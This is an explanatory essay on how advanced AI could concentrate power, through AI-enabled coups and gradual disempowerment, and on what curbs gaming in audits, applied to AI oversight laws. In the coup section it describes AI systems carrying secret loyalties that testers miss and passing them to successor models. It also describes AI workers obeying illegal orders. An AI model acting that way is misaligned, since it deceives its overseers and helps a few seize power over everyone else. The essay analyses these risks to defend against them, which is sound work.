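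Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to programmers whose values he hated, using al-Qaeda as his example. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, and they couldn't expect him to adopt theirs. Each side could only recommend something general, such as including all of humanity and allowing for one's own mistakes. That advice works on people who fear they might be wrong, but it doesn't restrain the character he calls Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world.

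Even well-meaning programmers would have to decide how to combine people's wishes. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, and thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Suppose that in every 100 people, 60 favour a plan, each with a preference of strength 1, and 10 oppose it, each with a preference of strength 8. The opponents win by 80 to 60. If the programmers cap each preference at 5, that technical choice reverses the result, and the supporters win by 60 to 50 even though nobody's wishes have changed.

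They would also have to decide whom to include. Yudkowsky would start with the billions of people alive today and let them choose whether to include chimpanzees later, so the chimpanzees would depend on the goodwill of those already included. He was unsure how to treat infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. He also considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. This would give one person a veto over everyone's future.

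Yudkowsky accepted much of this objection. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and that programmers would have a huge influence whether they liked it or not. He answered that the procedure should be able to rewrite itself, so that people's extrapolated wishes could correct the programmers' mistakes. This would help with honest errors, but if the first version counted the wrong people or weighted them wrongly, those same people, with the same weights, would decide whether to correct it.

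### What the winners would owe everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a less technical proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his "common good principle", people should develop AI that far surpasses humans only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He thought companies could accept this and still make money. For example, in an early version of the windfall clause, a firm might keep its first trillion dollars of annual profit and share anything above that equally among everyone on Earth.

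Such a firm would share out $800 billion of a $1.8 trillion profit, or about $100 for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people. That is trivial for most Americans but a great deal for someone living on $2 a day. The recipients would still have no say in how the firm used its AI, so a company could meet the principle's requirement to share income and make every important decision itself.

Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn developed the idea in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They argued that everyone alive when such AI arrives should get some share of the benefits, because everyone will have shared the risk. They also wanted the transition to avoid concentrating wealth and power far beyond what people accept today. They added that if AI makes the world enormously rich, a tiny fraction of its resources could satisfy many people's needs and ideals.

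The few who control advanced AI might not share its benefits even if sharing would cost them little. Proposals for sharing the benefits describe what these few would owe, but someone would still need enough power to make them pay.

### AI without human accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how the winners might escape any such pressure. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse, resign or warn others. Advanced AI might do their work instead. The plotters could be heads of state, military leaders or the people who run an AI company.

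Suppose a plot needs 20 people, each with an independent 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If AI systems can replace 17 of them, the plot needs only three people, and the chance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%. Real people's choices aren't independent, because plotters pick sympathisers, and undecided people often join whichever side seems to be winning. The choices of identical AI systems are even less independent, because if one copy of a model would obey an illegal order, thousands of others probably would too.

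Davidson and his co-authors identify three developments that would make a coup easier, one of which is an AI workforce openly loyal to an institution's leader. Today a leader who gives an unlawful order has to find people willing to carry it out, and employees can resist, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's dismissal and Brockman's political donations. A leader whose AI workers obey every instruction wouldn't face that resistance. However, AI systems that put the law above their boss could be a better safeguard than human staff, since nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. Whether AI workers make a coup easier or harder therefore depends largely on who can change their instructions.

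The loyalty might instead be secret, meaning that an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. A government could buy a system from a company, believe that it served the public and discover too late that it served someone at the company. This removes a different check, because officials can't object to a plan they don't know about. If AI systems later did most of the work of building their successors, they might also pass the loyalty on. Testing helps, but it could miss a loyalty that appears only in circumstances the testers never tried. Davidson and his co-authors describe a possible future risk, not a documented case of a company doing this.

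Opponents could also be outmatched if a few people had exclusive access to the most capable AI. Today, people trying to stop an illegal seizure of power usually have tools similar to those of the people attempting it. A group with far better AI for planning, persuasion or attacking computer systems could overcome even opponents who had noticed the danger in time.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common concerns were the concentration of power and AI-assisted progress made in secret.

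Automation could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of a rival. If its AI systems double its speed for a year while the rival continues at the old pace, it makes two years' progress in that year and ends it 15 months ahead. If the rival gets the same help, the gap doesn't widen in this way. The researchers disagreed about how likely a runaway lead is, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier developers.

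### The slower route

Ordinary people could lose power without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, a share fairly stable for over a century, and household spending accounts for around 70% of the economy. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI took over most of this work, people could still vote, but they would lose much of the bargaining power that now supports their vote.

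For example, suppose a government that cares only about revenue can spend $10,000 on a child's schooling. If the schooling adds $50,000 to the child's lifetime earnings and the government collects 30% of that in tax, it gets back $15,000, so it would pay for the schooling. If AI does most of the valuable work and schooling adds only $10,000 to earnings, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $7,000. Voters might still insist on good schools, but the government would no longer have a financial reason to provide them.

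Companies would face a similar change. A firm that needs skilled staff has to offer decent pay and conditions, and it loses money if they strike. If it could run on AI instead, it would have less reason to share its income with workers, and competition might force it to replace them even if its managers would rather not. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as automation looks likely, which would speed up the change.

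Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Its rulers can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal, and people who pay little tax may take less part in politics. By contrast, they note, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education to develop their economies, and both countries later became democracies.

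Political scientists disagree about how much resource income harms democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, after allowing for other differences between countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's earlier institutions may matter more than the income.

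AI could make a government less dependent on its people than oil does, because oil states still need human soldiers, doctors and police, and sufficiently advanced AI might replace many of them. But oil usually belongs to the state, while the profits from AI go first to companies. A government would have to tax those companies to live on AI income, and multinationals are already good at moving profits abroad. The companies might therefore become as independent of the public as the government.

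If most people lived on a government payment funded by AI profits, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the state would gain economic leverage over its citizens as they lost theirs over it. Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that this always ends badly. They do little paid work and often rely on the state, yet politicians in democracies try hard to please them because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom have elderly parents and expect to retire one day. No country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone's work is needed.

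Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that a few people would end up in charge. Officials and executives might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that no human group had much control. A small elite could gain power early on and then lose it the same way as everyone else.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled while people still did a third of all valuable work, they would have less bargaining power than today but far more than in the full scenario. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make. With these figures, people could tell whether the process had started without assuming where it would end.

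### Would existing checks hold?

Competition among developers is probably the best protection against exclusive access. Leads have sometimes been short, as Anthropic's was with Mythos. But rivals can't easily detect a secret loyalty in another company's model, and a head of state might be able to command several companies at once. Competition could also speed up the gradual loss of human influence, because it pushes firms and governments to replace people before their rivals do. A policy that makes a coup less likely may therefore make this slower scenario worse.

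Open models would help journalists, courts and smaller countries keep up, and they are hard for a government or company to take back. However, a model is of limited use without computing power. A government that can run a million copies of a model can do far more with it than a newspaper that can run 100. Open models also make dangerous capabilities available to people who would misuse them.

A court can stop a company or a president from illegally seizing power only if police and officials carry out its orders, and AI might replace them. Courts and regulators have more power beforehand, when a company still needs contracts, customers and legal permission. Two attorneys general acted early by placing conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, although those conditions don't cover hidden loyalties.

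Elections depend on people in a similar way, because they only work if a defeated leader leaves. Voters could still slow the gradual scenario by electing politicians who would, for instance, tax AI profits or require human officials in the police and courts. The 2026 midterms suggest that AI money doesn't always prevail when voters care about an issue. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because politicians might come to rely on AI so much for advice and drafting that elections would change little. The outcome may depend on whether voters act before they lose their economic bargaining power.

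Rival states would have strong reasons to stop one country from dominating the world, but they could do little about a coup inside that country. They might even make a coup easier, because a president who fears falling behind a foreign rival has a plausible reason to gather the best AI under one command, keep it secret and skip outside checks.

### When safeguards concentrate power

Measures to prevent misuse can themselves concentrate control of advanced AI in a few organisations. If 1,000 organisations hold a dangerous capability and each has a 1% chance of misusing it in a year, misuse by at least one of them is almost certain. With three organisations, the chance falls to about 3%. That is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous capabilities, but it leaves those three organisations with exclusive control of them.

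Governments have begun to use this kind of power. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government issued a directive in June 2026 that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute's median expert had just given a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. A government might have good reasons to restrict a model, but it could also use the same power to favour loyal companies or deny useful tools to its critics. If it kept its reasons secret, the public might struggle to tell whether the restriction was justified.

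Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also explained why certain remedies could be worse than the problem. A single national AI project, for example, would make models easier to protect from theft, but whoever controlled the project would have few rivals.

Dividing control can reduce this danger. Suppose a single overseer has a 10% chance of approving an abuse of power. If three independent overseers each have the same chance and at least two must agree, the risk falls to

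3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. The benefit disappears if one president appoints all three and they always vote together. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing access to powerful capabilities among several independent parties, checking models for secret loyalties and applying the rules to a developer's own leaders. Narrow restrictions also help. A rule that keeps everyone from using AI to design a virus gives much less power to its enforcers than a rule that lets them decide who may use AI at all.

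### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers take these dangers seriously. The research group AI Impacts surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, between 69% and 72% thought that each of several scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, AI making inequality worse, and dangerous groups gaining access to powerful tools. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

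These answers show widespread concern, but they aren't estimates of probability, because a researcher might be extremely concerned about something unlikely but terrible. Researchers who worry about authoritarian control also don't necessarily expect an AI company to stage a coup, and experts in machine learning don't necessarily know much about how governments fall.

The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. If 70% of those who replied were concerned but only 40% of the others were, about 43% of everyone invited would be concerned. Portfolio reports that researchers at frontier companies were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey has run four times since 2016. Repeating it helps track changes in opinion but doesn't remove a bias that is present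 every time.

The wording of a survey question can shift expert forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that people who choose to work on AI are unusually optimistic about it. Questions about concentrated power may be just as sensitive to wording.

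In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance of at least five authoritarian states in the top ten. Experts who gave higher figures argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

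The forecast doesn't identify who would take power or whether they would need AI to do it. It also can't separate AI's effects from those of other things that might accompany rapid progress, such as mass unemployment or war. But people can check it against the index in 2040, which they couldn't do with a general expression of concern. A single result couldn't prove a 25% forecast right or wrong, but the same panel has made forecasts with earlier deadlines, and its record on those will help readers judge how much weight to give its longer-term forecasts.

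## What has reduced gaming in other industries

Regulators in older industries have dealt for decades with companies that mislead inspectors, manipulate measurements or look for loopholes. The best evidence on what works comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, in which researchers randomly chose which factories would face a new system. Evidence from English hospitals, Volkswagen and corporate tax shows cause and effect less clearly, but it covers kinds of gaming that the experiment didn't.

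### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors. The auditors were supposed to measure each factory's emissions in three seasons and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

The system had safeguards, but they weren't enough. Auditors needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

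Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half used the new system, and the rest kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
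| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, then 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat checks | Very few | Unannounced checks on 20% of readings |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for particles in smoke were within the legal limit, but when independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 in every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100.

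Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new system. Their honesty depended on who hired them and who might check their work.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to improve. A few very dirty factories in the old system also affected the average, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to about 0.11 standard deviations.

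Honest reports mattered because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the factories got all of them together. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the researchers began to pay for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the changes probably also depended on each other. A factory could bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody checked the auditor's work, and an auditor whose work was checked would still want a reputation for leniency if they relied on factories for future business.

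Under the new system, fees nearly doubled and the repeat checks cost extra. The researchers raised the money themselves, but a permanent scheme would need public money or a levy on factories. With a levy, factories would still pay for the audits but couldn't withhold payment from an auditor they disliked.

### Hospital targets in England

The Gujarat auditors lied about a measurement. People can also distort a measurement by changing what they do while someone is measuring, as English hospitals did when the government began to rate them in 2001. Each hospital received a star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

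Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission. In the other UK nations, which did not use star ratings, the share of patients on the waiting list who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the system worked in England.

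Some of the reported improvement was false, though. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients got through the emergency department within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. About a third of ambulance services had altered their recorded response times to meet an eight-minute target. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them, and others kept patients outside in ambulances until staff could treat them within four hours of letting them in.

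Patients suffered when hospitals neglected care that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood recommend making measurements less predictable. Suppose a hospital needs 20 extra nurses to meet a target. If officials measure it in one announced week each year, the hospital can hire the nurses for that week. If officials pick a secret week at random, the hospital has to employ them all year to be sure of passing. Officials can still publish how they choose the week and, afterwards, which week they chose.

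This proposal has not had a test like the one in Gujarat. It would also keep honest managers from preparing, and a hospital that happens to be measured during a flu outbreak would look worse than an equally good one measured in June. Measuring over several random weeks would be fairer but more expensive.

An AI evaluator could use the same method by keeping a large private collection of safety tests and drawing a different sample for each model. A developer that trained its model to pass last year's questions would gain little. Two models might face tests of different difficulty, however, so the evaluator would need to include some of the same questions in both tests to compare the models.

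Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures, a gap that Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". Officials had reason not to look too closely, because ministers could take credit for the improvement. A similar problem could arise in AI if a government that wants its own companies to win a technological race also decides how thoroughly to inspect them.

### Volkswagen and testing on the road

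Volkswagen cheated by installing software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official laboratory test and fully switched on the emissions controls. On ordinary roads the controls did less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed laboratory tests. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using illegal software, and the company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

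Volkswagen committed fraud rather than using a loophole, but road tests also discourage lawful tricks, such as designing a car to do well in the exact conditions of the laboratory test. The European Union made road tests binding for new diesel models from 2017.

Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and driving style affect the results, so European regulators allowed a margin. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and the first binding road limit was 2.1 times as high, or 168 milligrams. A generous margin avoids punishing honest carmakers for unfavourable test conditions, but it also lets some polluting cars pass, and carmakers have a reason to lobby for a larger one.

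For AI, the equivalent of a road test is to examine the product that customers use. An evaluator could buy access anonymously and repeat the tests that the developer reported. This would quickly expose a difference like the one between Meta's two versions of Llama 4. An evaluator could also study a sample of real conversations, but users would have good reason to object unless someone removed their personal details first.

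These methods work only after release. A car that pollutes for a month does limited damage before regulators recall it, but an AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do irreversible harm in that time. Developers also use powerful models internally before they sell them, when outsiders cannot buy access.

### Tax rules and the purpose behind them

Better measurement doesn't help when a company openly does something the law allows. Tax authorities have long experience with this problem. In one common method of tax avoidance, a multinational's subsidiary in a high-tax country borrows from a sister company in a low-tax one and deducts the interest from its taxable profit. The group then pays less tax, even though the interest stays within the group.

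More than 90 countries now limit interest deductions. The usual rule lets a company deduct interest of up to 30% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with an exemption for smaller amounts. A subsidiary that earns €100 million on this measure and pays €50 million in interest can deduct only €30 million. It pays tax on the other €20 million, which costs it €5 million at a tax rate of 25%.

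Jamal (2025), in *Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation*, studied more than 170,000 subsidiaries in 40 countries. The limit reduced tax avoidance, but investment fell by about 11% at the subsidiaries it affected. Investment rose by about 9% at other subsidiaries in the same groups, almost entirely abroad. The groups' total investment stayed about the same and their tax payments rose, so the main harm was to the countries that lost investment.

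Companies stopped moving investment abroad when the limit covered all of a group's subsidiaries. They then shifted investment between subsidiaries within the same country. Jamal concludes that international coordination makes these rules work better. His study is a working paper and compares companies that weren't assigned at random, but several methods gave similar results.

The limit is still a number that companies can plan around, and Jamal found that many reported interest just below 30% after it took effect. It follows the purpose of the law better than older rules based on a company's debt-to-equity ratio, because it ties the deduction to what the company earns, but it applies regardless of why the company borrowed.

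Many countries therefore also have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials or courts ignore an artificial arrangement if a main reason for it was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the law's purpose. The EU directive that required member states to limit interest deductions contains one. Under such a rule, a judge in the invented profit-rule example could combine the profits of the company's two halves, even if legislators had forgotten the affiliate clause.

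Jamal didn't measure the effect of general anti-avoidance rules, so his results are not evidence that they work. Like other broad standards, these rules leave honest companies uncertain about what is allowed, and an official with wide discretion could treat some companies more harshly than others. Advance rulings, in which a company describes its plan and asks whether the rule applies, can reduce the uncertainty.

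### Who hires the AI auditor in Illinois?

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply.

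The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closes some familiar loopholes. Its revenue test combines the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting into two companies. Its count of computing operations includes later fine-tuning, which closes the gap that let reasoning models fall below some earlier thresholds.

The audit system looks much more like the old one in Gujarat. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The audit clause doesn't require the state to approve the choice, and it doesn't stop the developer from hiring someone else the following year. The auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient.

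The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. But it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and it can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets but make the audit harder to repeat. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, which it must explain. The law appears to let it redact the state's copy as well.

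The penalties in Illinois's frontier AI law are small for a large developer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of a year's sales. A bad audit report could still hurt the developer's reputation or strengthen a lawsuit against it, but Gujarat's regulator had a stronger penalty available because it could cut off a violator's electricity.

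Illinois could make its audit system more like the one tested in Gujarat without changing what auditors look for. Developers would pay into a state fund, and the state would assign auditors from an approved list and pay other experts to repeat a fifth of the work. If an audit costs $20 million, repeating a fifth of it would add about $4 million. A public register of auditors, like the one proposed in California's AB 1405, would help build the list but wouldn't by itself stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

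### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

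The board committee is useful because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers it is checking. But the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. They know the technology best, but this lets them help decide how strict their own audits will be.

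On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In November Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, alleged that the accord has a "giant loophole", and in *Schellman CEO* (2026) she asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements, but the Gujarat results suggest that she is right to ask.

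Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. An evaluator who is present while the company trains and tests a model can notice problems that an annual visitor would miss, including problems with models the company never releases.

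Working so closely with a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial. An embedded evaluator also depends on the company for access to its building and computers. If the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and can remove them, their position will be much like that of auditors under the old system in Gujarat.

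Evaluators' right to speak is just as important. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The post was still critical, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily silence an evaluator, but outsiders can't know what a company would have refused to approve. A stronger arrangement would give evaluators a fixed term, money from a shared fund and the right to warn a regulator without the company's permission.

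### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the researchers had more volunteers than they needed. But few organisations can competently test a frontier AI model, and many of the people who could have worked for a developer or hope to. Strict conflict-of-interest rules might leave almost nobody to choose from.

A small market also makes each client more important to an auditor. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 factories a year, so a fully booked team lost about 7% of its work if one factory left. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income. Paying auditors centrally may therefore matter even more in AI, although assigning them randomly will do little if only two or three are available.

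AI tests also go out of date much faster than pollution tests. A smoke monitor that is accurate this year will probably still be accurate next year, but the best models' score on one coding test more than tripled in eight months. An auditor who visits once a year could approve safeguards for a model that the developer has already replaced. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a report with each new model and a summary, normally every three months, of any risk assessments of internal use.

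An AI auditor's work is also harder to check. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, so the researchers in Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy. But experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. If they were paid for agreeing with each other, they might learn to give the most predictable answer. Repeat checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether it released the same model it tested.

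Developers also know far more about their models than inspectors do. The West Virginia researchers could test a car on the road without the manufacturer's help, but anyone who wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer's help. Employees can provide some of the information that inspectors lack. The Illinois law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting system and lets the staff responsible for catastrophic safety risks use a state hotline. An auditor who could interview those employees in private would depend less on what managers chose to show.

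### Matching the remedy to the problem

No single remedy deals with loopholes, capture and rewritten promises, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Loopholes | Capture | Rewritten promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses and pays the auditor | Exposes false claims of compliance, but not lawful gaps | Protects auditors, but not legislators | Little help | Higher fees |
| Unpredictable tests | Discourage preparing only for the test | Little help | Little help | Results are harder to compare |
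| Tests in ordinary use | Expose products that behave differently under test | Let outsiders check a lenient regulator | Little help | Less precision, and some harm may come first |
| Rules that look to purpose | Cover gaps that nobody foresaw | Little help | Help only if a law or contract contains the promise | Legal uncertainty |
| Outside consent before a promise changes | Little help | Little help | Makes promises harder to drop | Companies are slower to correct bad promises |

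Rules that let courts consider a law's purpose are the most direct remedy for loopholes. Using AI to test a draft law for loopholes before it passes could reduce how often courts need those rules. Unpredictable tests and road tests are more useful when the rule is sound but companies prepare for the test.

Capture is the hardest problem to solve with these methods, because companies can use their influence to remove the remedy. New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but it was dropped after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That alone doesn't prove capture, but even a perfect system for choosing auditors can't help if legislators remove the audit requirement.

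Illinois's law gives some protection against a weaker federal replacement. It lets developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as strict. The voluntary accord wouldn't meet this condition, because it doesn't legally require anyone to have an audit. The condition keeps developers from choosing an easier standard, but lobbying could still persuade Congress to override the state law.

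Audits don't prevent a company from rewriting a promise either. Under the Illinois law, a developer writes its own safety plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate could delete that promise in March, continue training in April and pass an audit of the new plan in December. It could also start relying on the weaker plan before anyone outside the company had read it.

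Requiring a developer to announce any weakening of its plan 90 days before it took effect would help, because legislators, customers and employees could object while the old promise still applied. Requiring an outside body's consent would be a stronger safeguard, but that body might block a sensible change or become too friendly with the developer. An emergency exception could let the developer fix a dangerous mistake immediately, provided that someone else decided what counted as an emergency.
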